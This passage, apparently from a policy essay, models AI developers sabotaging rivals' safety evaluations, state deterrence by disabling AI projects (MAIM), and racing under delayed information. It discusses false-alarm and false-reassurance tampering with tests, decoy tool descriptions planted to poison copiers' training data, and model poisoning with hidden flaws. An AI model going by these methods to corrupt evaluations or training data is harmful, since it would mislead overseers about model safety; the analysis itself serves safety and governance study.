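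The alarm goes off with probability q if someone has broken the terms in that round, and with probability f if nobody has. Each developer gets v = b − c = 2 in a round of mutual sharing and w = g − h − 2ℓ = −1 in a round of mutual sabotage. With a discount factor of δ, permanent mutual sabotage is worth W = w/(1 − δ). The value V of keeping to the arrangement satisfies

V = v + δ[(1 − f)V + fW].

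A developer that cheats for one round does best to cheat in every way it can. It takes its partner's findings, sends worthless ones in return, and sabotages the partner's evaluations. That gives it b + g − ℓ = 6 in the round instead of 2. The extra 4 is the cost of sharing that it saves plus its net gain from sabotage, or c + g − ℓ. In exchange, it raises the chance of an alarm from f to q, and an alarm costs it the difference between V and W from the next round on. Sharing therefore survives if

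c + g − ℓ ≤ δ(q − f)(V − W).

Subtracting W from both sides of the equation for V and rearranging gives V − W = (v − w)/(1 − δ(1 − f)), so the condition becomes

c + g − ℓ ≤ δ(q − f)(v − w) / (1 − δ(1 − f)).

With δ at 0.9, the results are as follows.

| Chance of a false alarm per round (f) | Chance of catching a breach needed (q) | Average payoff per round to honest developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
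| 0 | 0.15 | 2.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.1 |

Without false alarms, catching about one breach in seven is enough to sustain sharing, because a developer that cheats risks losing many future rounds of it. False alarms make a real alarm less informative and shorten the arrangement, so a cheat has less to lose. When the false-alarm rate per round, f, is 0.2, honest developers get their first false alarm after five rounds on average, and they gain barely more from the arrangement than from ignoring each other. If f is above about 0.37, sharing fails even if the alarm catches every breach.

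Some of the assumptions may overstate the appeal of sabotage. The saboteur gains 4 while the victim directly loses only 3 (h), but in a two-player contest for a fixed prize, one side's gain can't exceed the other's loss. Raising h to 4 lowers the required values of q to 0.11, 0.21 and 0.51. The same values apply if h stays at 3 but a developer can tell immediately that the findings it received are worthless. A saboteur would then do better to keep sharing real findings as cover, which reduces its extra payoff from 4 to 3. A steady supply of useful findings is therefore poor evidence that a partner isn't tampering.

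The assumption that the game will continue, by contrast, lowers the required q. If each round also carries a one-in-five chance that the race ends and eliminates all future payoffs, the effective discount factor drops to 0.72 and the required q rises to 0.52, even with no false alarms.

These conditions divide the possible outcomes in three:

- If ℓ + qF is at least g, neither developer gains from sabotage, even in a single round.
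- If ℓ + qF is below g but q is high enough for the repeated game, the developers can keep sharing because each fears losing the other's cooperation.
- If neither condition holds, this arrangement breaks down and both developers sabotage.

Mutual sabotage is also an equilibrium in the middle case. A developer that expects its rival to tamper with its tests has no reason not to do the same, even if both could have sustained sharing. Where a developer gains nothing from sabotage, it still may not share, because sharing lowers its payoff by 1 in every round. Sharing is much easier to sustain if each developer can see when the other stops sharing.

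### False alarms and false reassurance compared

The shared cost ℓ depends on what the saboteur does to the test. It is close to zero for false-alarm sabotage, or negative if the delay gives safety work time to catch up, but it could be large for false-reassurance sabotage. The next table changes only ℓ.

| Shared cost (ℓ) | q needed in one round with F = 10 | q needed with repetition, f = 0 | With repetition, f = 0.05 | With repetition, f = 0.2 |
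| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.86 | Impossible |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

At ℓ = 4, sabotage no longer pays even if nobody could ever detect it.

In the repeated game, shared danger reduces what a saboteur gains and makes the mutual sabotage that follows an alarm worse. Both effects are weak with false-alarm sabotage. If ℓ is −0.5, mutual sabotage is worth 2 per round to each developer, the same as mutual sharing, so the threat of it deters nobody. This partly reflects the assumption that g is larger than h. If both are 4 and ℓ is 0, repetition requires a q of 0.28, 0.45 or 0.98, depending on f. These values are lower than those in the first row but still well above those for riskier sabotage.

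A developer might also find false-alarm sabotage easier to justify to itself. Chowdhury and Gürtler distinguish sabotage, which people commit for material gain, from punishment for breaking a norm, but they note that the two become hard to tell apart when a powerful party can shape the norm to suit itself. A company convinced that its rival is reckless could see a false alarm as a public service while also profiting from it.

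Yet false alarms can create danger later. Suppose that one model in five is dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A flagged model has a 69% chance of being dangerous. If sabotage raises the share of safe models flagged to 40%, that chance falls to 36%. A developer that learns its alarms have become this unreliable may start to ignore them, including the real ones, which would create a risk that the saboteur didn't intend and would share.

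A more basic problem with false reassurance as a competitive tactic is that it helps the rival release its model sooner. The saboteur benefits only if the release later goes badly enough for the rival. Suppose the saboteur loses 2 from the early release, and an accident would benefit it by 8 through the damage to the rival but also harm it by 4. If the chance of an accident is p, the saboteur's expected gain is 8p − 4p − 2, or 4p − 2, which is positive only if an accident is more likely than not.

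In the test example, a model that passes has about a 3% chance of being dangerous. If sabotage makes the test miss 40% of dangerous models instead of 10%, that chance rises to 10%. Even if every dangerous model caused an accident, the saboteur would expect to lose 1.6. To expect a gain, it would need to know much more about the model than the owner could learn from the test, perhaps because it had run its own tests and found a serious fault. And if the accident were bad enough to end both companies' profits, the saboteur would gain nothing.

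So false-alarm sabotage looks like the more plausible threat from a company that is trying to win. A company would prefer false reassurance only if it thought differently about disaster, because the deterrent is the loss the saboteur expects to suffer. A company that considers the danger imaginary will estimate ℓ as near zero even when it is high, and may expect a rival's accident to bring nothing worse than bad publicity for the rival.

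Sabotage can also have the opposite of its intended effect if the target suspects it. A developer that suspects its tests are falsely reassuring may add more tests and delay the release, which makes its model safer. If it suspects false alarms, it may release sooner. Both forms of sabotage work best on a developer that trusts its tests completely.

### The cost to the saboteur's own prospects

Sabotage could also hurt the saboteur by making restraint impossible to sustain. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, slower safety research raises the minimum hazard at which firms will pace together. The model does not include sabotage, but corrupted evaluations could presumably slow safety research by misleading researchers.

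This case uses a hazard of 0.6 and the growth and discount rates from the earlier example. When safety progresses at a speed of 0.5, the minimum hazard for pacing is 0.5, so pacing is an equilibrium. If sabotage cuts the speed of safety progress to 0.3, the minimum rises to 0.7 and pacing is no longer an equilibrium.

Pacing firms can grow only as fast as safety does, so slower safety progress lowers the value of pacing together from 0.400 to 0.370 per unit of current profit. Racing together is still worth 0.385, so both firms now prefer to race. The saboteur ends up about 4% worse off than if it had left the evaluations alone and both firms had kept pacing. The chance of a disaster in the first unit of time (30 years for firms that discount at 10% a year) rises from zero to about 45%.

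A 4% loss may not deter sabotage. A selfish company would go ahead if it gained more than that through a larger market share or a better position in the race. Almost all the damage would fall on people who had no part in the decision.

The size of the effect also depends heavily on the parameter values. At a hazard of 0.6, pacing fails once the speed of safety progress drops below 0.4. At a hazard of 0.9, the speed would have to drop below 0.1. At that higher hazard, the firms would keep pacing at a speed of 0.3, but they would grow more slowly and each would be worth about 7% less.

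Tampering with one company's tests probably couldn't slow safety research that much. The threshold in the model represents the general state of safety knowledge, and other researchers might never see the corrupted results. Damage on this scale is more likely if the results spread, for instance because many developers rely on the same test or build safeguards on a false published finding. False alarms might even speed up safety research for a while, if the victim works hard to fix a problem it doesn't have.

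### Decoy tools and the Cursor decision

AI companies do sometimes act to make things harder for a competitor, though neither of the two cases below involved a safety evaluation.

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding tool. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reports that the leak exposed around 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files. Anthropic confirmed the leak and blamed "human error".

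Programmers who read the code found a setting meant to interfere with distillation. When it was on, Claude Code sent a request to Anthropic's servers to add descriptions of fake tools to the model's instructions. Anyone who recorded the traffic and trained a competing model on it would include these descriptions in the training data, and the competing model might learn to call tools that didn't exist.

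The defensive reading seems natural. *Against racing to AGI* mentions accusations that developers had distilled competitors' models through ordinary API access, and Anthropic had accused OpenAI of using Claude data for competitive purposes. Such decoys harm only someone copying the model. Chowdhury and Gürtler treat protection against theft as one of the costs sabotage imposes on its targets, rather than as sabotage.

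It is also unclear whether the decoys had any effect. The setting worked only in Anthropic's own command-line tool, and only if the company had switched it on remotely. A copier could have avoided it by removing one field from each request. The leaked code doesn't show how often Anthropic used the setting or whether any competitor trained on the results.

The method is still relevant because false-alarm sabotage could also work by planting misleading material in a rival's training data. The decoys suggest that a leading developer was prepared to spoil data for a competitor that took it without permission, but they aren't evidence that it would do this to a competitor that hadn't taken its data.

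OpenAI acted more openly when it decided in August 2026 to end the coding tool Cursor's access to its models, after SpaceX bought Cursor. SpaceX also develops the Grok models, so OpenAI would otherwise have been supplying a direct competitor. Economists would call this raising a rival's costs, which Chowdhury and Gürtler include among the broader meanings of sabotage. But a company may have ordinary reasons not to supply a competitor, such as protecting its models from distillation.

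Cursor's owners knew what OpenAI was doing and could look for another supplier, retaliate in kind or complain to regulators. Tampering with a safety evaluation works only while the victim doesn't know about it, so OpenAI's willingness to cut off a rival in public is weak evidence of what it or any other developer would do in secret.

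## The view that the threat of sabotage keeps rivals in check

Sabotage for commercial gain depends on secrecy, but a threat of sabotage can only restrain a rival that knows about it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes such a threat between states, which it calls *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). Under MAIM, no state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, because each expects its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds.

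### The argument and its premises

A state that alone controlled superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might develop weapons that no rival could match. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that either prospect would push rivals to act, and that American promises of peaceful use would not reassure Russia, for example. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation builds the next.

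The threat deters only if rivals can see a bid coming, can stop it, and can do so without starting a war they would fear even more. Hendrycks and Khoja defend the first two conditions by pointing out that security at most AI companies is lax enough for foreign spies to follow their work. They add that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

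The third premise depends on an *escalation ladder*. States would start with covert interference and, if that failed, move on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on facilities, and finally wider hostilities. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. Putting data centres far from cities would also limit civilian casualties from an attack.

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but it relies on stopping a project beforehand, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack. In Tan's model of a nuclear standoff, a first strike succeeds with probability π and wins a prize V, while a failed strike brings destruction D. If striking carries no penalty of its own, it is worthwhile only when V exceeds (1 − π)D/π. With an even chance of success, the prize must be larger than D. With one chance in ten, it must be more than nine times D. But the loser of an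 AI race, in his model, has nothing left to strike back with. MAIM would move the punishment earlier, when the laggard can still inflict it.

### How reliable the sabotage has to be

Some invented numbers show how much the argument demands. Suppose that a successful bid for dominance is worth 10, and that an attack costs its target A. A state that neither bids nor suffers an attack gets 0. Let d be the chance that a rival notices a bid and stops it in time, and f the chance that the rival attacks a state that isn't bidding. A bid is then worth 10(1 − d) − Ad, and restraint is worth −Af. Restraint is at least as good if

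d ≥ (10 + Af)/(10 + A).

| Cost of an attack to its target (A) | d needed if f = 0 | d needed if f = 0.1 | d needed if f = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

The first row describes an attack that destroys the project and little else. Strategists call this *deterrence by denial*, and it works only if the project is nearly certain to fail. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours halting the development of superintelligence, doubts that sabotage is that reliable. A developer whose training run goes wrong can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In exercises where people play the American and Chinese governments, both sides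 often sabotage each other's projects and both keep advancing, but more slowly. The essay reports no exercise in which sabotage stopped AI development, but acknowledges that the sample is small.

In the bottom row, the attacker also hits targets unrelated to AI. This *deterrence by punishment* can work even when sabotage is much less reliable, but it brings the states closer to war.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND object that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having it destroyed. If so, A is close to zero and a threat of sabotage would almost never be enough to deter the state. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race, because that state must spend money on protection and may choose less risky methods. This is plausible, but it defends the weaker claim that sabotage slows a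 bid for dominance instead of preventing it. *Against racing to AGI* also concludes that deterrence would probably slow AI progress without stopping it permanently.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives rough probabilities for the case where China threatens an American project. He estimates a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone. If China expects that, he estimates a 60% chance of attacks that delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one researcher's judgements, and he warns that a state's willingness to attack depends partly on how it expects the other to respond.

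His first premise is open to dispute. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI wouldn't let a state safely disarm a nuclear rival. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them, and the attacker could never test its plan realistically. If Fearon is right, there is much less reason to sabotage anyone's AI project. In the same collection, Karl Mueller in effect replies that leaders act on what they believe, so an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could still lead to an attack.

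### What a state would have to see

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold sets out the main objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). A state can't disable a rival's bid for dominance that it doesn't recognise, and Arnold thinks the United States and China would each often misjudge whether the other was making one.

Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but a better algorithm, a new model design or more efficient use of data could matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and AI developers in January 2025 with R1, a model that cost much less to develop than the leading American ones. Counting DeepSeek's chips would not have revealed the improvements in its methods.

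A breakthrough may also come before spies can report it and governments can respond. At least a dozen American companies were developing frontier models when Arnold wrote, some of them at several sites, so spies would have many places to watch. Spying to monitor a rival's project is hard to distinguish from spying to copy it. A state that fears sabotage also has strong reason to hide its progress or spread false information about it.

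MIRI adds that developers themselves can't predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and that a model's abilities can grow after its main training ends. Automation of research also increases gradually, so a state could move towards an intelligence recursion in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack.

If a state misses the signs of a rival's bid for superintelligence, the rival may win before anyone intervenes, and a rival that expects this has less reason to hold back. A false alarm exposes a state to attack for something it hasn't done. In Arnold's example, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud computing service, and American officials mistake this for a rush towards superintelligence. Frequent false alarms raise the required d in every row of the table, because a state that may be attacked anyway gains less by holding back.

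High stakes make false alarms harder to ignore. Suppose that a rival makes a bid for dominance in 5% of years, and that intelligence services flag 80% of bids but also 10% of the years without one. Only about 30% of their alarms are real. But if a rival's dominance would do a state 100 units of harm, and an attack sure to prevent it would do that state 10, the state should attack whenever it thinks a bid is more than 10% likely. It will therefore attack after each alarm, even though most are false. Arnold describes how this could lead each side to consider striking first, for fear that the other will strike as soon as it suspects a breakthrough.

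### The replies and the proposed repairs

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that states would spy on each other and consider sabotage even if no one had written a theory about it. This seems right as a reply to people who blame MAIM for the danger, but it doesn't answer the doubt about whether deterrence would work, because states with poor information would still miss warning signs and attack by mistake.

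They also expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to notice it. They don't think deterrence needs an exact red line (a threshold that triggers a response). American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested that threat.

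Their reply on attribution is only partly convincing. They point out that a developer can fear losing its project without knowing who might destroy it. But they also say that a state can use an early, limited attack to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. This works only if the rival recognises the damage as sabotage and knows which state is objecting, and a covert attack may leave it unsure of both.

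Better monitoring would help most. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so they don't have to rely on spies. MIRI finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a breach unless it can already detect one. Hendrycks and Khoja see the process as gradual, starting with ordinary espionage and adding inspections as states come to want them. That avoids the circularity only if espionage works reasonably well at the start.

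MIRI would move the red line to something easier to see, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. States would then also give up or postpone many of AI's benefits. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* similarly suggests reducing capabilities and infrastructure so that a secret bid takes longer. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think civilian and military AI are too alike for ordinary arms control. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards, such as distinct hardware, that make military systems recognisable.

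The hardest disagreement concerns security. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. But if rivals can disable a project, thieves may also be able to steal from it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend nearly the reverse, making the AI industry more resilient so that attacks on it achieve less. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise prefers resilience and mutual restraint to threats of preventive war. But *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became resistant to every form of covert sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack. Protecting projects against theft could therefore remove rivals' less dangerous options for stopping them.

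### Companies as saboteurs and as targets

Companies can't easily take the place of states in this argument. A state that disables a foreign data centre risks retaliation, but no court is likely to punish it. A company that did the same would face criminal charges and lawsuits, and customers might leave if they learned of the attack. Its government could also cancel any contracts with the company or shut it down.

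A company couldn't even make the threat openly. MAIM requires states to tell each other what they would not tolerate, but if a company threatened in writing to disable a rival's training run, the letter could be used as evidence against it in court. Companies also have less to lose from falling behind than states do.

The threats available to developers are lawful ones. A developer can return to racing, sue, or cut off a competitor's access to its products, as OpenAI did with Cursor. It can also report a dangerous project to a government that has the power to inspect it and order it to stop. For two companies in the same country, this could achieve what MAIM relies on sabotage to do, with less danger of retaliation. But the government might not want to help. MIRI suggests that states may let their companies continue because they fear that any interference would make them lose the race.

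Companies would also be the main targets of sabotage by states. Delaney usually treats the United States as a single actor but acknowledges that private companies make many of its key decisions about AI. Foreign governments may not distinguish between the companies and the state either. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power. An attack meant to restrain the United States might therefore hit a company that had been careful.

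The threat of foreign sabotage could give rival companies another reason to hold back together. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, with the parameters used earlier, firms race at a hazard of 0.3 and can pace together once it reaches 0.5. If the prospect of a foreign attack on the whole industry added another 0.3, pacing would become possible. This holds only if an attack would permanently end both firms' profits and the likelihood of one would fall to zero when the firms stayed at the safety threshold. A foreign state more worried about losing the race than about safety might attack even if the firms paced, and if it attacked only the leader, the laggard would gain.

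### Sabotage compared with a resumed race

Rivals that have agreed to hold back could also use sabotage as the punishment in a trigger strategy. Recent formal models barely cover this. The states in the model by Roussel and colleagues can race or pause, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose only how fast to develop. Extending the earlier prisoner's dilemma gives some idea of the trade-off.

Each developer again gets 4 a round from mutual restraint, 5 from cheating and 1 from mutual racing, and b and f are again the chances that a public alarm goes off after a breach and without one. Let L be the total loss each suffers from a punishment, compared with staying in the arrangement. Cheating gains 1 immediately and raises the chance of punishment in the next round from f to b, so restraint holds if

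1 ≤ δ(b − f)L, or b ≥ f + 1/(δL).

Honest developers average 4 − δfL per round. The table uses δ = 0.9, f = 0.1 and an assumed payoff of −3 to each developer for a round of mutual sabotage.

| Punishment after an alarm | Chance of catching a breach needed (b) | Average payoff per round to honest developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race for one round | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| Race for three rounds | 0.27 | 3.4 |
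| Sabotage for one round | 0.27 | 3.4 |
| Race forever | 0.17 | 2.6 |
| Sabotage forever | 0.13 | 0.7 |

Permanent sabotage can work with the least reliable monitoring, but with this many false alarms honest developers would be better off racing from the start, which gives each a payoff of 1. One round of sabotage has almost exactly the same effect as three rounds of racing. Only the size of the loss matters here, so a longer race can usually replace a brief attack. Sabotage has an advantage when the cheat is about to win, because there isn't time for a longer race.

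These payoffs leave out another advantage of sabotage. Resumed racing brings on the danger the developers were trying to avoid. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a race with a hazard of 0.9 carries a 59% chance of disaster in its first unit of time (30 years at a 10% annual discount rate). An attack that stops the only project above the safety threshold would reduce the danger for everyone, including people who had no part in the agreement.

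However, a race that starts after a false alarm can end as soon as the developers realise their mistake, whereas a destroyed data centre takes a long time to replace. A developer punished by mistake may also see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack and retaliate. The threat of sabotage also has to be credible, as the threat to race can be in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and a company facing prosecution might decide not to carry it out even after a clear breach.

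Patell and Guest examine a punishment that would remove this last difficulty by taking effect automatically. A state would agree in advance that some of its key assets, such as weapons or AI systems, would be locked or degraded if there was evidence of a forbidden attack. They compare this to the Iran nuclear deal, under which a complaint of serious non-compliance would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. An override would let a powerful state escape punishment, but they see a risk of "disastrous false positives" without one. They suggest that the assets could be locked for a limited time instead of destroyed, which would make a mistake less harmful.

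### Stopping a project or blinding its tests

Sabotaging a safety evaluation does little to serve MAIM. If the sabotage makes a dangerous project look safe, the project keeps running and its owner has one less reason to stop. The false results may even mislead the saboteur's allies, because a government whose spies obtain them will see less need to intervene.

False-alarm sabotage looks more useful because it may delay a dangerous project. But it only works if the saboteur keeps it secret, and a victim that mistakes the false alarm for a genuine test result doesn't learn that trying again could bring another attack. If the model is in fact dangerous, the owner's tests may show that without any sabotage.

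Tampering with the model itself is harder to classify. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* includes "model poisoning", or deliberately corrupting a model, among the steps on its ladder of sabotage. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim to have done so, so that the United States would no longer trust them for military use. An owner that believed the claim might hold its models back. One that didn't might release a model with hidden flaws, which would work against the policy's purpose of preventing the loss of control of AI.

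## How delay, secrecy and doubt change what the models predict

A developer's threat to race, sue or sabotage can deter a rival only if the developer finds out what the rival has done. This problem doesn't arise in the pacing model described earlier, because each firm sees the other's capability at every moment. Economists and political scientists have also studied rivals that see less, or see it late, and not all of their results support more openness.

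### Cutting corners when someone might notice

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model a race of W rounds between two firms. In each round, a firm either follows safety procedures, which cost it c, or skips them and works s times as fast. The firms share a benefit b in proportion to their speeds. A firm that skips the procedures is found out with probability p, in which case its product earns nothing in that round. The firm that finishes first also wins a prize, B.

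Suppose that b is 4, c is 1 and s is 1.5, and leave the prize aside for now. Against a safe rival, a safe firm gets half the benefit minus the cost, or 4/2 − 1 = 1. If it cuts corners, its share of the benefit rises to 1.5/2.5, which is worth 2.4, and it keeps this with probability 1 − p. Cutting corners therefore pays if

2.4(1 − p) > 1, or p < 0.58.

If nobody ever finds out, these are the same Deadlock payoffs as in the race experiment described earlier.

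The threshold is lower against a rival that also cuts corners. If its rival is careless, a firm expects 2(1 − p²) from being careless too and 0.6 + 2.4p from being safe, because a safe firm gets the whole benefit whenever its rival is caught. Carelessness therefore pays only if p is below 0.43. Between 0.43 and 0.58, each firm does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so exposure at that level would keep only one of them safe.

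The final prize changes these results completely. The table shows a firm's average payoff per round against a safe rival when the prize is 10,000 and there is no risk of disaster.

| What the firm does | Race of 100 rounds | Race of 1 million rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follows safety procedures | 51 | 1.0 |
| Cuts corners, never caught | 152.4 | 2.4 |
| Cuts corners, caught every round | 150 | 0.02 |

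In the long race, the chance of getting caught matters about as much as it does without a prize. In the short race it hardly matters, because a firm that gets caught loses one round's sales and can still win the prize. Even a firm certain to get caught every time would cut corners in any race shorter than 10,000 rounds.

In the model, a careless firm may also suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. In the 100-round race, cutting corners is advantageous until the chance of such a setback reaches about 66%, whether p is 0 or 1.

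Han and colleagues also tried a longer penalty, under which a firm that is caught also loses its benefit in later rounds. This had no effect in short races, but in long races it worked as well as catching every breach. Taking away the prize would be far more effective. If a firm forfeited the prize the first time it was caught, a detection chance of about 2% per round would deter it in the 100-round race, because it would have to avoid detection for about 67 rounds.

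The paper's main results concern a population of firms that adopt whichever strategies earn the most. Some firms are always safe, some are never safe, and others start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. In short races, firms tend to become unsafe whenever the chance of a setback is below 78%, even though above 33% they would all earn more if they were all safe. Copying the rival doesn't help, because an unsafe firm's lead from the first round is enough to win the whole prize. In long races, the safe firms and those that copy their rival usually take over unless setbacks and exposure are both unlikely.

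A firm that copies its rival always knows what the rival did in the last round, even when p is 0, so p measures only what customers or regulators notice.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes monitor less, because in some long races firms are more careful than is good for social welfare. But they measure social welfare by the firms' average payoff, so people who would suffer from an accident without sharing in the profits have no reason to accept that conclusion.

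### Racing behind a deployment lag

A one-round head start decides Han's race. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let the size of the head start depend on how long a firm can hide its progress. A new model becomes public after a deployment lag, L, and only then starts to earn profits and create risk. Each firm knows its own current capability but sees its rival's as it was L units of time ago.

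The firms can try to keep to the safe pace with the same trigger strategy as before, but a firm that breaks the arrangement can now race unseen for L units of time. It builds a lead of (1 − g)L, where g is the speed at which safety advances, and keeps that lead after its rival starts racing too.

The earlier example had α = 2, β = 1, a discount rate of 3 and g = 0.5. Suppose that the hazard above the safety threshold is constant at 0.9. While the rival is still pacing, the cheat's profit grows at α − βg = 1.5. Profit that grows at 1.5 and faces a discount rate of 3 and a hazard of 0.9 has a value of 1/(3 + 0.9 − 1.5), or 1/2.4, if this goes on forever. Once both firms race, profit grows at only 1, and the corresponding value is 1/2.9. Combining the two phases gives the value of cheating:

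B(L) = 1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9)e^(−2.4L) = 0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L).

B(L) is 0.345 with no lag, the value of a joint race, and 0.417 with an endless lag, the value of racing alone forever. Pacing has a value of 0.400, so the firms can keep pacing as long as B(L) is no higher than that. Setting the two equal gives e^(−2.4L) = 0.232, so the longest lag at which they can keep pacing is L = 0.61.

The same calculation for other hazards gives the following limits.

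| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

Below a hazard of 0.5, both firms prefer a joint race to pacing, so even immediate disclosure wouldn't make them pace. At 1.0 or above, secrecy doesn't matter because even racing alone forever is worth no more than pacing. These two cases and the range between them are the three cases of Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 4. Joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag and every hazard, since a firm that is level with its rival can't reduce the danger by slowing down alone. A short lag can therefore make pacing possible but doesn't ensure it.

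Converting these units of time into calendar time shows how little we can learn about real companies from these figures. For firms that discount at 10% a year, one unit is 30 years, so the limits at hazards of 0.9 and 0.6 are about 18 years and 2.6 years. These limits are generous, but on this scale a joint race raises profits by only about 3% a year. If a joint race instead made profits grow at a rate of 100% a year, one unit would be a year and the limits would be about seven months and one month, but the firms would have to discount at an implausible 300% a year.

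The lag firms can tolerate depends strongly on their estimate of the hazard, whatever the units. Firms that estimate the hazard at 0.9 can tolerate a lag seven times as long as firms that estimate it at 0.6.

Some of the model's other assumptions favour cooperation. The lag has a fixed length that both firms know, and what they eventually see is always correct. In practice, a company can choose how long to keep an AI model to itself, and a rival may misread what it sees. The assumption that AI models create no danger until they are deployed works against cooperation, because it means a secret race carries no risk while it stays secret. If internal models could also cause a disaster, cheating would be less attractive.

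Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator work inside the company, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do. In the model, this helps because rivals learn of a breach sooner. An evaluator who reported only to the host company, or published a summary months later, would leave much of the delay in place.

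### Waiting for a rival to stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is final and the danger lasts until both firms have stopped. News that a firm has stopped is good news, but it arrives late, and the firm that stops first wants its rival to hear it quickly. Fudenberg and Koh assume that this news is always true and arrives at random at rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω.

In their example, profit grows at 0.5 with a firm's own progress and falls at 0.25 with its rival's. The discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard is 1. (For firms that discount at 10% a year, one unit of time is a year, and a race carries a 63% chance of disaster in the first year.) Per unit of current profit, the possible outcomes are worth:

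- 1/0.1 = 10 if both firms stop now;
- 1/(0.1 + 1 − 0.5 + 0.25) = 1.18 if both race forever;
- 1/(0.1 + 1 + 0.25) = 0.74 if one stops and the other never hears of it.

A firm that stops first starts from 0.74 and gains the difference between 10 and 0.74 if the news gets through, so its expected payoff is

0.74 + 9.26 × ω/(ω + 1.35).

This equals 1.18 when ω is 1/15. If the news travels more slowly than that, neither firm wants to stop first, and racing until disaster is an equilibrium. It can't be an equilibrium when firms see each other stop immediately.

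A rate of 1/15 means an average delay of 15 years on the scale above, and only a 6% chance that the rival hears the news before a disaster. Stopping first is still better than racing because success is worth more than eight times as much as a race. When a disaster is this likely, slow news is not a good reason to race, provided that each firm is sure its rival would respond.

If the news arrives faster than this, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of the example, but each would rather stop second. When the news takes one unit of time on average to arrive, a firm that stops first expects a payoff of 4.7, while one that keeps developing until it hears that its rival has stopped expects 6.9. This makes the game a *war of attrition*, in which both sides lose by waiting and each hopes the other will give in first.

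Faster news shortens the war of attrition because it reduces the gain from outlasting a rival but not the risk of continuing to race. Fudenberg and Koh derive an upper limit on how long, on average, the firms will race past the safe stopping point. With the example's numbers, the limit is about five months if the news takes a week to arrive and about 16 days if it takes a day. At the example's hazard rate, five extra months of racing would carry about a one-in-three chance of disaster. These figures are worst cases, and the formula gives no limit once the average delay exceeds about 19 days.

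### A rival that may never stop

Now suppose each firm suspects that its rival will never stop, perhaps because the rival thinks the danger is imaginary. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival a "crazy type". They measure trust by the odds that the rival is rational, meaning that it would stop if it expected the other firm to stop too.

The table compares a firm's options when it puts the odds that its rival is rational at 0.09, or about an 8% chance. The values for stopping at once and for waiting apply if a rational rival stops immediately, and the value for stopping first applies if a rational rival stops only when it hears the news.

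| Average delay of news | Stop at once | Wait for news, then stop | Stop first | Race forever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.33 | 1.51 | 1.79 | 1.27 | 1.18 |

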